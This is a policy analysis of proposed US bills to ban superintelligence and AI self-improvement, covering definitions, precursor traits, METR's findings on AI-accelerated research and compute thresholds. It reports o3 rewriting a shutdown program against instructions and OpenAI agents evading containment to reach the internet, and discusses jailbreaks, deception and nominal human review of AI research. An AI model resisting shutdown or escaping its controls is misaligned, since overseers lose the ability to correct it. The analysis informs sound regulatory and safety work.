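The comparison with monopoly cases works less well for punishment, because courts rarely send anyone to prison for monopolization, while this bill allows sentences of up to 20 years. The measurement objection is therefore a good reason for the department to publish its tests and rule on a system before anyone faces prosecution. It is a weaker reason to have no ban, since systems far above the limit would be easy to recognize.

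### The ability to destroy or disempower humanity

The definition based on danger avoids the problem of counting fields, but it is even harder to test. Evaluators can't let a system try to overthrow humanity, so they can only test separately whether it can do things like break into computers, persuade people or copy itself, and then judge whether these skills together would be enough. OpenAI's agents showed some of these skills in July, but what they did fell far short of disempowering humanity.

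A system must be able to "execute" its plan as well as make it, and whether it can depends partly on what it is connected to. The same model might be harmless without internet access and dangerous with a bank account and control of a laboratory. If a court judged the model as its developer had set it up, a company could comply by keeping it isolated. The sponsors would probably object that isolation failed last summer. If a court instead judged what the model could do with every connection it might someday get, the definition would cover far more systems.

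Whether a system counts as superintelligence could also change as the world changes. A system that could disable most power grids this year might be unable to do so once the utilities had fixed their software, and it would then be less able to disempower anyone. A ban on a particular program would therefore depend on how well other people had secured their computers, which would be odd but would reflect the actual danger.

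The sponsors seem to have revised this definition too. Their September 3 summary referred only to disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system that spread convincing lies about an election might undermine a government without disempowering humanity. According to both Cappelletti and Stan, the introduced version omits the reference to the government and adds "destruction". The addition makes clear that the definition covers a system that could kill people but not rule them.

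Either version leaves out a danger that clearly worries Sanders. A small group of people might use an obedient AI to take power from everyone else. The AI would supply much of the ability, but its owners would give the orders, so a defense lawyer could argue that the owners, rather than the AI, planned and executed the takeover.

### The definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had defined artificial superintelligence a year earlier in S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). *S. 2938*, Legisletter's summary of the bill, begins the definition with AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, and Congress Docket lists both that ability and superhuman cognitive performance. If a system needs both, a program that answers difficult questions brilliantly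 but can't work alone for long falls outside the definition. This definition is closer to what Sanders described on social media than his own bill is.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also depends much less on how superintelligence is defined, because it would not ban it. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, and a company that deployed such a system without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would also help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and propose what to do if that seemed likely, up to nationalization. In the Sanders–Casar bill, a similar definition could determine whether an engineer goes to prison. In the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the definition would only guide what testers look for, so imprecision would do little harm.

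S. 2938 could also help with some of the measurement problems. Its tests would have to be at least as demanding as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that people might use in the real world. Such tests give some idea of what a model can do once somebody has tampered with it, which a court would need to know to apply the phrase "can easily be modified". But the bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so a company might claim that ten specialized models working together were ten systems, none of them superintelligent. The sponsors of a ban would be wise to define a system more broadly.

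### The executive order on "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, a Trump executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI in general. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Trump had used the word in this sense the week before, when he declared that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and said the United States was well ahead of China.

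The order would not widen the ban. If Congress defines a term in a law, courts apply that definition, so no prosecutor could treat a shopping chatbot as illegal because an agency calls it Super Intelligence. The order could have a greater effect on public debate. Voters may mistake the bill for a ban on all AI, and may also think that Trump has promised to build what Sanders wants to outlaw, when Trump was talking about the whole industry. Pollsters who ask about a ban on superintelligence will now have to define the term.

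## What the bills forbid in AI that improves AI

Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before the system exists, however Congress defines the term. All three proposals would therefore also stop AI development at an earlier point, when AI starts improving AI, though they define that point differently.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Khanna bill | Narrow RSI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any system with one of six precursor traits | Self-improving models, and models that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Recursive self-improvement (RSI) |
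| Effect of human supervision | None on the most important trait | Makes some changes legal, perhaps all | Unspecified |
| End of the ban | None specified | When federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | When there is "better control on the situation" |
| Stage | Introduced | Summary | Idea |

### The six precursor traits

The Sanders–Casar bill's full name for a precursor trait is "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the test is whether the trait "could lead to" superintelligence, Reason reports. Displaying even one of the six would make a system illegal. Reason identifies two of the six, and Roll Call identifies three more:

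- The system can "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". This trait comes first in the bill.
- It can get around restrictions to hack into computers.
- It can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping people do it better than they could without the system.
- It can deceive humans.
- It can modify its own functions.

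The sixth is probably the ability to resist being switched off, although neither outlet mentions it. On September 3, Sanders's office listed "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous abilities the ban would cover, according to Gizmodo.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits. Deployment includes internal use, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by reserving a model for its own engineers. The ban on possession matters most for models that anyone can download. It would apply to a hobbyist with a copy on a home computer, even if a company in another country trained the model. The ban on funding would affect investors, and perhaps a foundation that pays for university research.

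The sponsors' first plan was less strict. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes a new agency that would "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks. Under that plan, a developer could presumably have kept a system while repairing it. If possession is illegal, the developer breaks the law during the repair unless an exception applies.

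Stan, relying on the sponsors' guide to the introduced bill, treats self-modification as a warning sign in an AI system, which sounds like a reason to monitor the system. Reason reads the bill itself as making the same ability a reason to outlaw the system. A court would follow the bill over any guide to it.

Some of the traits, read literally, describe harmless software. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, bluffed, which is a way of deceiving humans. A spam filter that adjusts itself when someone reports a message modifies its own functions. Nobody expects either to lead to superintelligence, so their legality would depend on whether a listed trait is illegal by itself or only when it could lead there.

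A court would probably look for a way to exempt the poker program. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had put irritating chemicals on her rival's doorknob. The federal chemical weapons law, read literally, covered what she did, but the court decided that it didn't apply, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. A judge could likewise decide that nobody would ordinarily call a spam filter a "superintelligence precursor". That reasoning wouldn't help a frontier developer whose model can do AI research, because that ability worries the sponsors most.

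### Khanna's prohibitions

Besides self-improving models, Khanna's bill would ban models that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to Stan. Khanna said he did not base the bill on what AI executives asked for. As well as METR, he consulted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of self-improving AI for about two decades, and Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist human control.

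In a 2025 experiment, Palisade observed almost exactly the behavior that Khanna's clause on shutdown controls addresses. Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer might shut down before it had finished. In some runs, o3 rewrote the program that would have shut the computer down, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown.

The clause on containment, meaning the limits on which computers and networks a system can reach, fits last summer's incidents less well. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, but a system can do that without changing the controls. If the final bill mentions only changes, a company could argue that its model's escape was legal. Khanna could fix this by adding the words "or evade".

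"Core objectives" will be harder to define, because a language model has no single line of code that sets its objectives. Its behavior results from its training and its developer's instructions. A model might change its objectives by rewriting those instructions or by choosing the examples used to train it further. But further training nearly always changes a model's behavior a little, so somebody would have to decide when a change was large enough to affect an objective.

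These clauses are still much narrower than the corresponding trait in the Sanders–Casar bill. For example, a programming assistant that writes itself a small tool for searching files and keeps using it has modified its own functions, but not its objectives, containment or shutdown controls.

### What Casar has said about the narrow bill

Casar has described the narrow RSI bill only briefly. In the interview that Reason cites, he said that until there is better control, "we cannot just allow RSI to go unabated". This is milder than "Ban RSI", which he had posted a few days before the interview came out, because it would also fit a law that slowed RSI down or allowed it only under supervision. But he was speaking off the cuff and may not have chosen the word "unabated" carefully.

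His answer about how a ban would work is more informative, because he referred to the Sanders–Casar bill. The obvious way to make that bill "skinny" is to keep the first precursor trait and drop the other five, the new department, and the general pause. The result might fit on a page, but it would outlaw every model that can automate AI research, which could include every frontier developer's most valuable products. A bill modeled on Khanna's summary would be about as short and would leave many of those models legal.

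### Banning an ability or an activity

The Sanders–Casar bill bans systems based on their capabilities, while Khanna's summary seems to target what systems actually do, since the agency would approve "the activity".

A company might have a model that can run AI research from start to finish, but sell it only as an accounting assistant and train it to refuse any request to work on AI. The company would violate the Sanders–Casar bill just by having the model, but it wouldn't violate Khanna's bill, at least until somebody got the model to start improving itself.

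Training a model to refuse a task usually leaves the underlying ability in place, which is why jailbreaks work. A reliable refusal would keep a developer within a ban on the activity of improving AI, but a ban on the ability would require the developer to remove the skill itself. That would be difficult, because AI research mostly requires ordinary skills, such as writing code, finding bugs, designing experiments and reading statistics. A model that can do all of these for a drug company can probably do them for an AI company too.

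Federal drug law also covers precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. One of them, pseudoephedrine, is both a common cold remedy and an ingredient of methamphetamine. Having it is a federal crime only if the owner intends to make an illegal drug, or knows or has good reason to believe that someone else will. The Sanders–Casar bill has no such exception for useful purposes, although its criminal penalties depend partly on the violator's state of mind.

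Congress treats machine guns more strictly. Since 1986, federal law has prohibited most people from owning newly made ones, whatever they plan to do with them, because once somebody misuses a machine gun, it is too late for the law to help the victims.

Supporters of a ban on the ability can argue that AI is more like the machine gun. Once a company has a capable model, it may need only spare computers and a decision to start a self-improvement loop. A thief who copied the model could start one too. A ban on the activity is especially weak when the model itself acts. If the model secretly disables its shutdown controls, the company finds out after the violation, when it may no longer be able to switch the model off.

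Unlike a machine gun, a model that is good at research has many peaceful uses. A complete ban on the ability is reasonable if one unauthorized self-improvement loop could be catastrophic and inspectors couldn't catch it in time. If such loops take months and need large data centers, a regulator has time to intervene, and banning only the activity would prevent most of the danger while sacrificing far fewer of those uses.

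### How much must a person do?

A model that greatly accelerates AI research has the first precursor trait even if engineers choose every experiment and check every result. Reason also notes that "greatly" applies only to acceleration, so a system that automates the research is covered even if it works slowly.

Khanna's summary gives human involvement more weight, but how much depends on what the phrase "on their own" modifies. In Stan's account, the phrase ends the clause about objectives and controls, and it may or may not also apply to models that "recursively self-improve". If it does, a company could legally run a self-improvement loop as long as people took part; otherwise, their participation makes no difference. The bill's title, the Human Control Over AI Act, suggests that Khanna cares most about loops without people, though it is weak evidence of what the clause means.

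If human involvement makes a loop legal, the bill must also define involvement. Suppose a model proposes 2,000 changes to its own training code each day, and one engineer has to approve them. Over an eight-hour day, the engineer has about 14 seconds for each change. That is too little time to understand the changes, but the engineer could still approve them all, and the company could truthfully report that a person had done so.

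A stricter rule could require people to review each new model before it helps to build the next, which would also limit how fast the loop could run. In the earlier example, the loop speeds up with each new model and never needs more than 24 months in total. If human review adds one month per model, the first ten models take about 33 months instead of 23, and the first twenty take about 44 instead of 24. The company can't produce more than one new model a month, however quickly the AI works.

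Reviewers would have to understand what they were approving, which will get harder as models improve. Companies would also want to shorten the review, since a rival with a two-week review could produce new models up to twice as fast. Congress would probably have to set a minimum length for reviews or have the agency do them.

The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem because its rules don't depend on human involvement, and people who worry mainly about the speed of AI progress will prefer this. Research accelerated by AI is fast even with people in charge, and it leaves the rest of society less time to prepare. But for people who worry mainly about losing control, it makes little sense to treat a well-supervised research tool the same way as a model that retrains itself without supervision.

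### Permanent or conditional

In Reason's account, nothing ends the Sanders–Casar ban on precursor traits, so it appears to be as permanent as the bill's ban on superintelligence. A later Congress could repeal it, but the new department could not lift it just because a developer had proved its system safe.

The sponsors have lost at least one potential supporter, the cognitive scientist and longtime AI industry critic Gary Marcus, because the ban is permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone. He supported a new AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps "one that lasts for a number of years", until people know much more about regulation and alignment.

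The announcement that Marcus was criticizing did not mention precursor traits. These traits give him more to object to because they extend the ban from a hypothetical superintelligence to tools that researchers could use for many other purposes, including safety. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI that would help work out how to control more powerful AI. The first precursor trait covers AI research in general, so it would apparently cover such a system. A ban could therefore slow safety research that might one day make the ban unnecessary.

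The sponsors could reply that nobody knows how to build a system that helps only with safety, because a model that can design a good alignment experiment can also design one that makes models more capable. They could add that a temporary ban on RSI makes little sense alongside a permanent ban on superintelligence if RSI is the most likely way to reach superintelligence. This second argument is good if a self-improvement loop would be hard to stop partway. But if a company could stop the loop safely, the loop might produce a system that was excellent at medical research and still far from superintelligence, and a permanent ban on RSI would keep people from benefiting from that system.

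Khanna's bill requires an agency's approval as well as federal safeguards, so writing the safeguards would not by itself legalize RSI. The agency could refuse every application for decades or approve the first one it received. The strength of the ban would therefore depend heavily on who ran the agency, and a president who dislikes AI regulation could weaken the ban by appointing someone who agrees.

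Casar's condition for ending the ban in the narrow RSI bill is "better control on the situation", which leaves open who would decide that control has improved, and how. Control might mean that the companies have better security, that researchers can reliably predict what a model will do, or that the United States and China have reached an agreement. The ban could last a year or half a century, depending on which he means.

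### The missing definition

Reason correctly objects that the Sanders–Casar bill never defines "recursive self-improvement." This omission weakens the bill less than it seems to, because the prohibition covers systems with precursor traits. A court could therefore apply it without deciding what the term means.

A ban that lists traits is also easier to enforce than one that defines the process. A self-improvement loop may involve several models and thousands of small changes over many months, and each step may look legal on its own. To enforce a ban on the process, a prosecutor would have to show that the steps together formed a loop. With a list of traits, an inspector can examine one system at a single point in time and check whether it can do AI research, even before any loop has started, which is when the sponsors want the law to take effect.

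The list is still vague, however, because it relies on the words "automate", "greatly" and "could lead to". A company would be unsure whether its model was legal, and a definition of RSI wouldn't help. Reason's complaint would be more convincing if it addressed those words.

The objection is much more serious for the narrow RSI bill, which would have nothing else to rely on if Casar didn't reuse the first trait. It could also become a problem for Khanna, whose summary makes "recursively self-improve" the test of what is illegal. Courts usually give a term its ordinary meaning when a law doesn't define it, but this term has no settled meaning. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would begin once a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual task, including the design of machines. In Good's sense, self-improvement starts only after somebody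 has built a superintelligence. Reason describes RSI as AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI, which could start much earlier.

A definition of self-improving AI would have to settle what "self" means. If one model trains a different model, which then trains a third, no system has improved itself, yet this is what the sponsors fear. A bill that covered only a model's changes to itself would be almost useless, because companies routinely train new models from scratch. The definition should cover AI that builds its successors, including cases where several models share the work.

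The ban also needs a minimum model size. A student could write a program that keeps revising its own code to sort numbers faster, which would literally be recursive self-improvement. Congress could exempt such programs by limiting the ban to models above a training-compute threshold. But a small model could direct the training of a much larger one, so the threshold should apply to the models the process produces as well as the one that starts it.

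The hardest part to write is the rule about repetition. If one round is enough, the law bans any use of AI to build a better model, but if it takes three, a company can stop after two, rename the project and start again. A drafter could avoid counting rounds by banning any process in which AI trains a more capable model without a person's approval, even once. This would ban the step that every loop needs, so the bill would not need the word "recursive". It would then depend on what counted as approval, which should require more than a 14-second review by an engineer.

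## How the self-improvement bans would apply to AI research today

The effect of these bans would depend on how much AI research is already done by AI. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data, and from Google DeepMind, which published its own figures in October. Progress seems to have sped up at Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind, though the two used different measures.

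### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Most of the team supported the headline estimate that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

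A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. Deciding which program is worth writing is a different kind of work, and METR is unsure how far its finding applies to it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

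METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and hiring and other changes for the rest. On that guess, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace from 1 to about 1.8. If the overall figure were 1.3, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24, and if it were 3, to 2.6.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also worked only from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment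 from the companies it evaluates. But METR needs their permission for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticizes redactions.

METR found no company whose AI improves itself unaided. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them with AI.

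### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

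The two percentages are compatible, because a person can decide what a program should do and have Claude write all the code. Neither shows how much faster the research goes. Anthropic had earlier reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

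Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and that an internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Then, in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was more likely using the term loosely than describing a big change over a few weeks, since the article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If Congress banned RSI without defining it, a remark like his could be used as evidence against his company.

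*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about what this kind of help will lead to. Some saw it as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, and others as a mundane extension of existing software. A ban could apply to it whichever group is right.

### One project at four levels of automation

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at chemistry and plans to change the training data. Its current model could take on more and more of the work:

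1. An engineer asks the model for a program that removes duplicate and unreliable chemistry texts. The model writes it, and the engineer reads the code, corrects it and runs it.
2. A researcher picks six mixtures of texts to try. The model trains a small test system on each mixture, repairs whatever crashes and reports which did best.
3. The model decides what to try, runs hundreds of experiments, writes the training plan and trains the successor. A manager reads a report on the new model and approves it.
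4. Software replaces the old model whenever a new one scores higher, and then tells the new model to start on its own successor. Nobody looks at the results.

The table applies three tests to these cases. For the precursor trait, each row assumes that the work described is the most the model can do. The Khanna column assumes that "recursively self-improve" is read on its own, so that human participation makes no difference. If human participation does make a difference, the last column describes his bill better.

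| Work | Precursor trait in the Sanders–Casar bill | Khanna's "recursively self-improve" | Ban on self-improvement "without human involvement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code that a person reviews | Unclear | Probably legal | Legal |
| AI runs experiments that a person chooses | Probably illegal | Unclear | Legal |
| AI designs and trains a successor that a person approves | Illegal | Illegal if the successor does the same | Legal if approval counts as involvement |
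| No person takes part | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

In practice, the answer in the top row of the trait column would seldom apply to a company. The trait is a capacity, so a model that can design its own successor would be illegal no matter what the company used it for. Only a weaker tool, such as one that finishes lines of code as an engineer types, would have a good chance of staying legal.

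Khanna's wording is hardest to apply when a researcher chooses an experiment and a model does most of the work. The next model is better as a result, but the idea came from a person. Kavukcuoglu might call that self-improvement, while someone who reserves the term for AI that works alone would not.

A carelessly written ban might not cover even the fully automatic loop, because the company's lawyers could argue that an engineer's building and starting the software counts as human involvement. To prevent this, Congress would need to require that a person take part in every round.

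### Would the trait test ban models already on sale?

The sponsors have given critics good reason to think the bill would cover today's leading models. As Reason points out, their September press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the first precursor trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Courts give sponsors' press releases little weight, but the statement also fits the evidence from Anthropic, which sells Claude models to the public. If the critics are right, Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI would still be true, because simpler software would be unaffected, but the ban could cover the leading chatbots that people use at work.

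A defendant could reply that automating the "process" of AI research means doing all of it. There is some evidence that models could not do that this autumn. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

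These are early results from a comparison with a single technique, and newer models may do better. Under the defendant's reading, though, the word "automate" might cover no model that existed in October, while it would cover nearly every frontier model if a court counted the automation of any substantial part of the research. Few companies would want to risk a criminal trial to learn which reading a court would accept.

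"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply, because the answer depends on what one measures. Anthropic's progress may be about 1.8 times as fast because of AI, and judges would disagree about whether that counts as great acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers must be much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

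Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as before for progress overall to be twice as fast.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing time for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two are equally important, so with a fixed amount of computing, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor:

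discovery rate ∝ √(labor × computing for experiments)

A company needs four times the labor to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times the labor to make them three times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

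Cotra's number depends heavily on her assumptions, as she says herself. Still, a prosecutor could honestly present the same year at the same company as a tenfold acceleration, and a defense lawyer could honestly present it as less than twofold. The size of the effect also depends on the baseline, since a new model might make a huge difference compared with research without AI but only a modest one compared with research using last spring's model. If courts used the second comparison, companies could keep releasing slightly better models indefinitely without any one of them greatly accelerating research.

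METR's evidence also does not match the bill's test, which concerns the capacity of one system. METR measured what a whole company achieved with several models, a large staff and enormous data centers. One of those models might speed up research much less in a university laboratory with a few rented processors.

Congress could replace "greatly" with a number, as Anthropic has done in its safety policy. One of the policy's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. This is clearer than "greatly", but Anthropic still had trouble deciding whether it had met the threshold.

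In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of its report, and METR calculated that one of the leading indicators there implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

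If a company's executives faced prison at a factor of 2, the company would have a strong reason to choose an analysis that gave 1.97. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much room it would have to choose. A numerical limit would therefore work only if the law also specified the method and assigned the calculation to someone outside the company.

### When a person only signs

A ban limited to self-improvement without human involvement would allow today's models to stay on sale, but it would not stop AI from speeding up research as it does today. People were still running the research at Anthropic when METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. If that estimate prompted Casar to post "Ban RSI" the next day, a bill with this wording would not address his concern. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report had a similar gap because it overlooked the chance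 that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The wording of the bans would matter more as companies moved from AI models that develop their successors with human approval to models that do so without people. But the only difference between the two might be a manager's signature. A model could design and run experiments and write a long report on them, which a manager could sign after a quick look. The research would then go on almost exactly as it would without the manager.

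This could happen even if nobody intended to evade the law. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As a model's judgment improves, managers who overrule it will more often be wrong, and each mistake will delay the project, so most managers would learn to approve the model's choices.

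Human involvement also doesn't guarantee caution. When a monitoring tool raised an alert during OpenAI's hacking test in June, the on-call staff looked at it and let the test continue.

Approval may soon become nominal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is shaky because it relies on a short series of ratings by Anthropic's own models, and research might get stuck on the parts that are hardest to automate. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the new Congress could easily take that long to write the bill.

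### How to measure human involvement

Asking the researchers how much they contribute is unreliable, because people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help them. In its May review, METR gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions.

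Experiments avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they are getting harder to run. When METR tried to continue its trials, many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. To find out how much people contribute, a company would have to run the research without them for a month and see whether the results changed, which the proposed bans would prohibit.

A company could instead log who makes each decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how this might work. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's programming tool and separates planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. In the chemistry project, such a log would show a clear change from the experiments that a researcher chooses to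 the successor that the model designs.

It could also mislead a regulator. In the same study, people with more expertise got more work out of Claude per instruction, so a short list of human decisions may come from an expert who gave excellent directions, and a long one from a beginner who kept interrupting. A company could also inflate the human share by having the model offer three plans, two of them obviously bad, and recording the manager's choice as a planning decision.

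The log would therefore need to show what the reviewers did with the AI's proposals. It would help to record how often they rejected or changed one, what they read before deciding, and whether they ran any tests that the AI had not designed. If a reviewer approves 2,000 proposals in a row, the log alone can't show whether the reviewer was inattentive or the proposals were all good.

Airport security agencies deal with this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch and recording how many the screeners notice. An AI company could similarly mix flawed proposals with the real ones, such as a training plan with an unannounced removal of a safety test. A manager who signs without reading would catch none of them. One who misses half of all flaws would have about a one in 1,000 chance of catching ten out of ten, so a regulator could learn a good deal from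 even a small number of planted flaws.

An outsider should plant the flaws, because a company could choose ones that are easy to spot. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. METR's experience suggests that voluntary access won't be enough. Partway through the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. An inspector with legal authority could insist on completing such a check.

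If capable reviewers with plenty of time still missed most of the planted flaws, that would mean the research had become too hard for people to check, and a longer review wouldn't help. Congress would then have to decide whether one AI may certify another's work, or whether companies must stop doing research that no person can follow.

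## The pause and federal approval of advanced AI

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin at once and cover every system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to Stan, who takes these details from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Because the pause depends on training compute, which a company can calculate, applying it would not require defining superintelligence or measuring how much people contribute to AI research. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need federal permission to build or sell advanced AI.

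If a company were halfway through training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens when the bill became law, it would have to stop and wait for the department. To release the model, it would then have to get a charter, file a plan, finish the training and ask for approval. A model with precursor traits, such as the ability to automate AI research, would be illegal at every stage.

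Sanders defends the sudden stop by comparing AI development to a car heading for a cliff. When he introduced the bill, he said "you hit the brakes" in that situation, because easing up on the gas isn't enough.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, because for each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore reaches the threshold at about 167 billion parameters. The company's model, with 200 billion, would exceed the threshold by 20%.

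Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. The table applies the formula to the company's model and three real ones, using the figures their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
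| The company's model | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion at a time. It competed with the best public models of its day on about a third of the compute that would trigger the pause.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10<sup>25</sup>, but it lets developers keep working after they cross the threshold. They must assess their models' risks and report serious incidents.

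By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, of which GPT-4 was probably the first. There must be considerably more now. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

Developers would not reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations by accident. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford but a hobbyist or a typical university department could not.

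### Do later stages of training count?

When the bill takes effect, the company has trained its model on only half of the text, using 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is still below the threshold. The company could continue training to 8.3 trillion tokens and stop just below the threshold. The model would probably be only slightly worse than the one it had planned.

But developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning after the main run. When Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that this stage had taken about as much compute as the main run. If the same were true of the company's model, its training compute would total nearly twice the limit.

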